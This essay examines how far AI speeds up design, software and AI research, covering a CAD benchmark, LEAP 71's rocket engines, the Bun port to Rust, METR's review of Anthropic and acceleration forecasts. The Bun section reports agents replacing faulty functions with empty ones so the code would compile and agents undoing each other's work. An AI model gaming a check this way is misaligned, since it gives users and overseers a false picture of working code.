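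The contractor's engineers had chosen a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. The team built and tested the best antenna from each program, and Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the helix. By the team's figures, a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the contractor's. The first evolved prototype took about three months of one person's work and the contractor's took about five, so the whole job went less than twice as fast with the computer.

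The second round was more impressive. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the mission's requirements changed while the first antennas were in testing for flight. The satellites had a new orbit, so the antennas had to cover different directions. The team made small changes to the programs, mainly to how they scored a design, and had new antennas in under a month.

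Designing the antenna was close to an ideal problem for a computer. Physicists have known the laws of radio waves since the 1860s, a simulator can apply them accurately to a bent wire, and the antenna has almost no parts that move or fit together.

### Can a language model design a part?

Both older methods need an engineer to turn the problem into numbers first. A language model can start from a sentence or a drawing and write the commands for a computer-aided design (CAD) program. In a 2025 evaluation, Picard and colleagues used only a block with a single hole. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, 55 cases from engineering practice. Astra could run code, inspect its CAD models and revise them before finishing.

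The researchers then checked the results, including whether each model was a valid solid, with a closed surface that does not cut through itself. A model that fails this check does not describe a definite object for a factory to make.

| Task | Result | Typical errors | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of part | 12 of 12 correct | In a harder version, Astra mistook a pipe coupling for a valve | 2–4 |
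| Find holes, slots and other machined features | 3 of 6 fully correct | Counting two holes as one, or plain surfaces as features | 24–121 |
| Build a model from engineering drawings | 6 of 8 fully valid | Missing details, and parts that do not fit together | 25–68 |
| Build a model from text | 12 of 12 met the listed requirements, 11 valid | Gaps, loose drive parts, parts with no purpose | 23–197 |
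| Build a model from images | 6 of 6 valid | Flat facets in place of smooth curves | 9–221 |
| Rebuild a shape as an editable model | 4 of 11 valid and passed every edit | Holes that close or disappear after a change | 1–112 |

The text cases are the closest to ordinary design work, because half of them described only what the object should do and left Astra to choose the shape and dimensions. Astra met every requirement on the researchers' lists after an average of four rounds of revision. But some of the mechanisms could not have worked, because a drive component was loose or did not touch the part it was meant to move. On two harder assemblies, neither model was valid.

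Appearance was also a poor guide to accuracy in the image cases. In one, the outlines of the model and the original overlapped by 99 per cent, but a point on the surface was 64 millimetres out of place. Part of that may be an error of scale, since the images showed no dimensions.

The editing test matters most to working engineers, who change dimensions constantly. Only six of the eleven rebuilt models were valid, and none of the three complex models were among them. The researchers changed ten dimensions in each of the six, one at a time, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. All eight failures came from two models, both with simple shapes. In one model, making a housing deeper covered its holes, because Astra had not linked the holes to the surface that moved.

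SolidWorks, whose file format Astra used for these models, has a professional exam that tests the same skill in people. Candidates build a part and then change its dimensions while keeping the rest of the design intact. Many engineers pass it, but Zou and colleagues did not test human engineers on the same cases Astra was given, so they offer no direct comparison of quality or speed.

Astra took about 67 minutes on average for a text case. At that pace, one copy running continuously would finish about 650 designs in a 30-day month. An engineer who spent 15 minutes checking each design would need 20 working days, so a single copy could keep one inspector busy. More rounds of automatic checking might not reduce the engineer's work, because Astra sometimes introduced a new error while correcting an old one, and its errors could grow from one round to the next.

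Other benchmarks also now test whether a design works rather than whether it looks right. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) sets design problems in mechanical, electrical and civil engineering, among other fields, and runs the answers in engineering simulators. *CADEngBench* (2026) tests assembly and physical simulation as well as editing. *CADWorld* (2026) makes agents operate a CAD program through its graphical interface, as a person does. The field changes quickly. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) is already the third version of a test first released in May 2026.

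### LEAP 71's rocket engines

None of those tests involved making anything, but LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has built and fired rocket engines designed by its program Noyron. The company says Noyron works without human intervention. The aerospace engineer Josefine Lissner and the entrepreneur Lin Kayser founded LEAP 71 in 2023.

Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that Noyron, which is not a language model, consists of algorithms, physics and rules, and that the same input always produces the same output. In *On Tribal Knowledge, LLMs and Computational Knowledge in Engineering* (2024), he argues that written rules are better than a neural network in fields with clear principles but few examples to learn from. If a device fails, the programmers correct the rule that caused the failure rather than correcting the drawing. Noyron resembles Lenat's Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand,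 but covers a far narrower subject.

The rules for the first engine came from Lissner's knowledge of aerospace engineering and from 120 academic journals, according to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*. Once the rules are in place, a user enters a few specifications, such as thrust, propellant and chamber pressure, and Noyron generates an engine design in 15 minutes to an hour. The phrase "without human intervention" therefore applies only to this final step, which follows the much longer work of putting the rules together.

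A TCT journalist watched the engine's test in England in June 2024, and Airborne Engineering, which runs the test site, confirms that the engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a ton. It burned for 3.5 seconds and then for 12 seconds, and an inspection afterwards found no damage. Lissner said the step from final specification to manufacturing took less than two weeks, which the company compares with months or years by traditional methods.

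Some of Noyron's predictions were wrong. Before lighting the engine, the engineers blew nitrogen through its cooling channels, which narrowed to 0.8 millimetres. They wanted a flow of 0.67 kilograms per second but got 0.583, because the channels resisted the flow much more than Noyron had predicted. A second attempt reached 0.654, perhaps because the first had blown out some debris, and rough channel walls may explain the remaining shortfall. TCT Magazine later reported that the engine also stayed cooler than expected when it fired. LEAP 71 revised Noyron after both surprises.

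The University of Sheffield, whose team prepared the engine, repeats the claim that Noyron designed it autonomously. In the same announcement, it credits its team's guidance and experience for the engine working first time, and says the team gave Lissner practical feedback while she developed the software. Both accounts can be true if "autonomously" refers only to running the program.

The company has since fired about one engine a month, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, an article based largely on company statements. It describes two methane engines that have four times the thrust of the first and went from specification to firing in under three weeks. One ran steadily. The other, an aerospike, which has a central spike instead of the usual bell-shaped nozzle, fired only once because of trouble at start-up. Kayser has said that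 every engine in the monthly series worked, which is fair if an engine that reached full pressure once is counted as working. Fraunhofer ILT, a German research institute, also reports that an earlier aerospike fired successfully at the first attempt, though it heat-treated that engine and so is a partner in the project.

These tests are good evidence that Noyron can quickly design a working combustion chamber and injector, but weaker evidence that it can design a complete engine. The 2024 engine took its propellants from pressurised tanks, whereas most large rockets need turbopumps, which are among the hardest parts to design. Twelve seconds is also a short test for an engine that may have to burn for minutes and restart. Firing tests of a 200-kilonewton engine may provide better evidence. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a manufacturer in Shanghai had printed the engine and that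 the tests would follow later in the year, but no results seem to be public yet.

One customer plans a more cautious use of the software. In *TEC partners with LEAP71 to speed up next-generation rocket engine design* (2026), The Exploration Company announces a five-year licence to use Noyron for the geometry of engine components. The company's engineers will check the designs with their usual analysis and tests.

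### What people still decide

Someone has to choose the requirements, and a program will satisfy them as written. Astra lost no marks for its loose drive parts because no item on the list required them to be attached. An experienced engineer adds hundreds of such requirements without thinking. Software can learn many of these, but others depend on facts outside the design, such as which orbit NASA will choose or which fuel a test site can supply. LEAP 71 changed its engine's propellants two weeks before manufacturing because of what the test site could supply. Noyron could redesign the engine at once, but it could not have determined that the change was needed.

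People also have to supply the manufacturing rules. Noyron had rules for 3D printing, but they covered less of the machining that followed. On advice, LEAP 71 had made every hole 10 per cent too small, so machinists had to finish all of them, including some that needed only a screw thread. Some outlets were angled at 105 degrees, although a right angle would have halved the machining time and made little difference to performance. Once somebody notices such a mistake, Noyron can avoid it in every later engine, which is an advantage over relying on engineers to remember it.

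Safety margins are partly a matter of calculation and partly a choice about risk. Kayser suspects that engineers use generous margins because they have never organised their knowledge properly, while Drexler blamed the variability of bulk materials. Both are probably right to some extent, but margins also protect against loads that nobody foresaw. Airliner wings generally have to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke at 1.45 times that load, about 3 per cent below the target. The calculation had been very good, but Airbus still had to reinforce the wing. A program could work out how much fuel a margin of 1.4 would save and how many more accidents it would cause, but regulators and the public would have to decide whether to accept that margin.

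Certification then requires evidence that the finished machine meets the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that approving a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years. Kayser argues that Noyron will make certification easier because it records the reason for every dimension and can reproduce any design exactly. The records should help inspectors find the cause of a fault. Reproducibility is less valuable than it sounds, because a wrong rule would put the same fault in every engine. Human engineers would not draw the same part identically twice, yet regulators certify their designs by examining and testing the result.

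Making thousands of parts fit together may be the hardest of these jobs to automate. No factory makes a part exactly to size, so engineers give each dimension a tolerance. If ten parts in a row can each be 0.1 millimetres too long or too short, the whole row can be out by 1 millimetre. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the typical total will be about √10 × 0.1, or 0.3 millimetres. An engineer who designs for 0.3 millimetres can use cheaper parts but must reject some assemblies. The right choice depends on the cost of the parts, the cost of a rejected assembly and how much error is acceptable to the neighbouring parts, which may belong to another company.

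Even with good software, large projects can produce parts that don't fit together. Airbus engineers in Germany and France used different versions of the same CAD program for the A380, and some of the cables were too short when workers came to install them. The aircraft has about 530 kilometres of wire, and the problem helped to delay deliveries by about two years. One AI system with a single model of the whole aircraft might have avoided that mistake, and automated engineering could save a great deal of time this way. In Zou and colleagues' tests, though, Astra produced parts that fitted together in only one of three small assemblies.

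## How much faster is a whole project when AI does the design work?

Software is the best place to measure how much AI speeds up whole projects. A program costs almost nothing to manufacture, and a computer can often test it within minutes, so the work doesn't have to wait for a factory or laboratory. In May 2026 AI agents finished the main work of one large software project roughly 30 times faster than a human team probably would have. But across many projects, developers who use AI release only about 30 per cent more software than those who don't.

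### The Bun port

Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Its programmers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which they must free the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The language Rust catches most such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he ported all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

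He spent about three hours working out with Anthropic's Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. About 50 automated workflows did the rest, with up to 64 agents running at once. Most of the workflows repeated the same loop:

- One agent translated a file or fixed an error.
- Two more agents looked for reasons why the change was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
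- A fourth agent corrected the faults they found.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. After fixing those, the agents ran Bun's own tests and cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, so the agents spent most of the 11 days getting the code to work.

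The agents needed supervision. Some undid each other's work until Sumner restricted the commands they could use. When he asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which met the request as written. He usually corrected the instructions instead of the code so that the same mistake would not happen again.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 6,000 hours, or about two engineer-years of 2,920 hours each. Each engineer would have had to translate about 700 lines every working day and get the tests to pass. The table shows how the estimate changes at other speeds. Its last column assumes that all 64 agents ran for the full 11 days, or about 16,900 agent-hours.

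| Lines per engineer per working day | Hours of human work | Engineer-years replaced | Human work replaced by each agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3,100 | 1 | 11 minutes |
| 700 (Sumner's estimate) | 6,000 | 2 | 21 minutes |
| 200 | 21,400 | 7 | 76 minutes |

By Sumner's estimate, one agent did in an hour what an engineer would do in about 20 minutes. This is a low estimate, because half of the agents were checking the others' work and fewer than 64 may have been running some of the time. Still, the port was fast mainly because many agents worked at once.

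Two engineer-years of work in 11 days is a rate of about 5.6 engineer-years a month. Doing a million engineer-years in a month would take about 180,000 projects like this one running at the same time, each with its own supervisor. The computing for the port cost about $165,000 at list prices, or about $80,000 per engineer-year, so a million engineer-years would cost about $80 billion. That is close to the $66 billion implied by Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, although the two tasks had little in common.

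Cutting the port from a year to 11 days makes it about 33 times faster, but that counts only the time until Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new code 34 days later, on 17 June. In early July, Bun's other users could still get it only as a test version. If a port by hand had also needed 34 days between merging and first use, the whole project would have taken 399 days instead of 45. By that count, the agents made the project about nine times faster.

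A port is also an unusually favourable case. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, and the work divides naturally into files. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they work whichever language Bun is written in. A team building something new has no old program to check its work against. Even with the old program and its tests, 19 known faults got through. In one case, a necessary command sat inside a debugging check, which Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the finished program. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

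Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He has an interest in the result, but Bun's code is public and other companies have begun to use the new version. There have also been other such ports. Anthropic reports that individual developers there moved ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages in a month.

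Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, because users would have gone a year without improvements. The agents made the port worth doing, which is a real benefit, but that doesn't mean Bun's other planned work will be finished 33 times sooner.

### From more code to more products

Studies of many developers give a better idea of the usual effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that set a public target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests they made (proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews) rose by a factor of 2.09.

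The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The timing also suggests a real gain, because output hardly changed when the company announced the target and doubled only after developers had used the AI tool for about nine months. Developers also worked a little more. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

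Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. The total gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

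Much of this gain did not reach users. The same developers started about 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Better engineering would not necessarily increase total use, since people have limited time for apps and a better app can simply replace a worse one.

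The researchers explain the loss by what economists call a weak link. A release needs several kinds of work, and a great deal of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the textbook formula with this elasticity,

output = (s ÷ A³ + (1 − s) ÷ H³)^(−1/3)

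Here A is the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work, each relative to its earlier level, and s is the weight of the AI-assisted part. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the amount of human work stays the same. If AI-assisted work rises to 2.8 times its earlier level, output rises by 24 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that the researchers measured for releases. If AI-assisted work rises a millionfold, output rises by 26 per cent.

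The equal weights are only an example, and the elasticity describes the tools developers had when the researchers collected their data. If agents also took over the human part, H would rise and the limit would go away. But as long as people do that part, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first one or two doublings of coding.

The human part includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and judging whether it is ready to release. Some teams save time by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, although weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently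 people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

Skipping a review saves time immediately, but any errors it would have caught will cause delays later. In the Bun port, agents reviewed each other's code and Sumner read only samples. That was reasonable because a million checks could also catch errors, but it would be much riskier without them.

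### Does AI research itself go faster?

AI research is the most important case for the million-year claim, because faster research produces better automated engineers. It is partly software engineering, but researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which measured its own models and staff.

In one of its tests, a model is given a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Anthropic's best model made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times. These figures measure the speed of the code, not the speed of research. The starting code must also have had a lot of room for improvement. When AlphaEvolve worked on Google's training code, which experts had already optimised, it cut the training time by 1 per cent.

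A broader measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

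In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace. The private version of the August report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

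The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

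METR based this estimate mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

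Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. The figure of 12 also describes the newest model in October, whereas 1.9 is an average over a year of mostly weaker models. Even so, the two figures fit the pattern in the earlier forecasts, in which staff would have to work 5 to 40 times faster for AI progress to double.

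METR's conclusion is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to score, which may exaggerate the improvement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, METR's assessment is more independent than anything before it, and it makes a doubling look more likely than Anthropic's public statements did.

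### Agents that can build but not judge

*When AI builds itself*, the essay in which Anthropic published many of these measurements, divides building a model into engineering and research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, suggests that agents are much better at engineering than at research. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

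The agents did all the engineering without help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. This test is stricter than most because the authors had already spent months on the same problem, and they may also have favoured approaches like their own. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the agents' main difficulty was not running the experiments.

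METR found a similar weakness when it added longer, more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but were still improving quickly at tasks a computer can check.

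Part of the reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can immediately check whether code runs or a proof is correct. It is much harder to use when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. The early stages of an assembler project would involve many such choices.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task AI can do, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of how fast AI works. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls any value above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks METR used until November 2026. The highest value clearly within that limit is about 12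 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with that horizon might take two hours or twenty to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish the agents' times.

The horizon doesn't measure the amount of work either. By METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the Bun port was work of this kind, so 64 agents could do two engineer-years of work even though no agent had a horizon near two years. Multiplying the horizon by ten is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than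 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a useful correction, but data from real work can understate progress. People tend to give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay much the same.

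## How much faster do forecasters expect technology to advance?

The best-known forecasts are that advanced AI will make technology, or at least biology, advance about ten times as fast as it does now. The leading sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI's effects to take decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). The faster forecasts count years of progress at the recent pace, whereas the million years in the design claim are years of engineers' work.

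MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there are roughly ten million working researchers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, they do about 570,000 engineer-years of work a month. Adding a million engineer-years a month would raise the total to 2.75 times its present level. If progress rose in proportion to the work done, each calendar year would bring 2.75 years of progress. With the exponent of 0.5 from the earlier example of duplicated work, each calendar year would bring about 1.7 years of progress.

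A million years of work in a month is a smaller claim than the current forecasts if the work is spread over all of research, but a much larger one if it all goes into a single field. A field with 1,000 researchers would get about 17,500 times its present effort. Even with the exponent of 0.5, it would advance about 130 times as fast if a shortage of thinking were the only thing holding it back.

### Amodei's compressed century

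In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that, once such AI exists, it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes the passage with this prediction in full. His ranges imply about 10 years of progress per calendar year, or between 5 and 20 at the extremes.

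In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later asked readers to suppose that 50 million such minds appeared in about 2027. Even working at human speed for only eight hours a day, they would do about 4 million engineer-years of work a month. His scenario provides far more thinking than the million-year claim requires, but he still expected biology to advance only about ten times faster.

His explanation is a list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

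- Cells, animals and laboratory equipment work at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists, for example, can't settle some of theirs without a larger accelerator.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful mind couldn't predict them far ahead.
- Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new ideas.
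- The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get round.

Amodei thought intelligence would make it possible to get around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing faster experiments, but never the laws of physics.

He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both mean at least 100 years of progress a year, but the longer period lets more experiments follow one another. If an experiment on mice takes three months, biologists can do four in a row in a year and forty in a decade, however many they run side by side. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* calls his vision inspiring but emphasises that biologists would have to run experiments much faster.

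### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, reach a similar figure for technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, in early 2025, the amount of thinking AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and each model needed a tenth as much to run. Total research effort would therefore rise sharply once AI does as much research as people, which they think is likely within two decades.

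A century of research that grows by 4 per cent a year equals about 1,260 years of research at today's level. To do that in a decade, researchers and AI together would have to do 126 times as much research each year as today, on average. If the effort grew steadily, it would have to reach several hundred times its starting level by the end of the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at a factor of 600 using a version of Charles Jones's equation, which allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.

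In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches the human total and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, a total increase of about ten million times. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress in that decade.

That calculation leaves out experiments and equipment. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required effort tenfold, to about 10,000 times the starting level, which is still well below the effort they expect to be available. The tenfold increase is the weakest step in their argument, because ten times as much thinking makes no difference if a test takes a year and nobody can find a way to avoid or shorten it. They do expect AI to find such ways, and suggest that the equivalent of millions of years of human research could go into designing the most useful experiments.

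They also point out that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. This is a good defence of a forecast about average progress, but it doesn't show that a particular technology, such as an assembler, would arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much faster progress than this because they think a superintelligence could do without most experiments, but they don't give a rate.

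| Forecast or claim | What it covers | Years of progress per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's effects on society | No figure, but change over decades |
| A million engineer-years a month | All research, if thinking is the only limit | 1.7 to 2.75 |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | About 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, main forecast | Technology on average | 10 or more |
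| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative scenario without delays for experiments | Technology on average | Over 30 |
| A million engineer-years a month | One field of 1,000 researchers, if thinking is the only limit | 130 to 17,500 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Technology designed by a superintelligence | No figure, but far above 10 |

### Factories that build factories

Forethought's researchers also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories without human labour. This is Drexler's loop with ordinary machines in place of assemblers. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives. In this version, the loop can start without assemblers, though they could speed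 it up.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training, estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He used input-output tables, the US government's records of what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and pays wages. Binder assumed that industries kept their present methods, that robots and AI did the human jobs, and that the economy put its output into building more of itself. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he finds that physical output would double about once a year, compared with every few decades now. After ten years at that rate, it would be about a thousand times larger.

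Growth would be slower at first. Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years, because only a small part of American industry makes machines and other capital goods.

Better designs could make growth faster, but energy sets a limit. If a power system puts everything it generates into building more of itself,

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

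where the payback time is how long a solar panel, for example, takes to generate the energy used in making it. Today's panels take roughly a year, so they could not double in much less than eight months. A payback time of 20 days would allow a doubling every two weeks. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks, given plenty of robot labour.

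Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these results in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Someone who reposted the interview objected that the results show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder assumes that machines can do every job.

Robots are far from that point. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The high-precision gearing in robot joints limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times as many as manufacturers make now.

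### Why the pace might hardly change

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and better AI mostly speeds up the first. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, their point is that buying more chips can't speed up the later steps.

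Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners had electric motors by the 1890s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one central engine. Self-driving cars also took decades, partly because the software had to learn from driving on real roads.

Slides by Narayanan show that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point. These figures come from early in the technology's spread, and programmers, at least, now use AI for far more of their work. But there is still a gap between trying a tool and depending on it. A recent example is the developers who wrote much more code with AI without releasing much more software.

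Other critics object to the style of the forecasts. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on advanced AI treat it as a magic solvent that will clear away human institutions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, so nobody can infer them from what it can do. Many people expected AI to swing elections, which hasn't happened, and few foresaw how many people would use AI companions.

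Slow adoption would matter less for the first assembler than for most products, because a laboratory could build one without anyone else changing how they work. Narayanan's argument that AI now has to learn by doing applies much more directly, because hardly anyone has done mechanosynthesis for AI to learn from.

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a related argument about the work itself, modelling an economy in which machines take over one task after another. If every task is necessary, the tasks hardest to automate limit overall progress, however fast the others become. In the simplest case this is Amdahl's law again, so AI would have to save 90 per cent of today's working time to produce ten years of progress per calendar year, and 99 per cent to produce 100 years.

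A new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, and human trials take over half of that time. If AI made everything before the trials instant, drugs would still arrive less than twice as fast. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that shorter trials with fewer patients could show the benefit of a drug with a large effect. This would help a great deal, although rare or delayed side effects would still take time to appear.

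Amdahl's law is consistent with slow progress at first and much faster progress later. If AI saves half of the time, the pace only doubles, but increasing the saving from 90 to 99 per cent raises the pace from 10 to 100 times the original. Years of modest gains would therefore be weak evidence against a large acceleration later. In the 2017 models, growth can become explosive once machines do everything.

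### Does AI progress already feed itself?

MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI could keep improving its own software faster and faster without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what this would require and whether it is happening now. They start from Charles Jones's equation for new ideas and add AI as one of the researchers, so that better algorithms make AI more capable of finding further improvements.

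The improvement sustains itself if this product is greater than 1:

loop strength = R × E × G

R is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast companies add researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates of about threefold a year for both rates, so R is 1. G is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its training becomes 2.7 times as effective, so G is 6.5.

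E is how much each extra point adds to a company's research effort. For the product to reach 1, a point has to add about 15 per cent. Nobody has measured this directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later said a newer model made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points by then, so the increase comes to 9 per cent a point. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56. AI would then speed up its own development, but the growth would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

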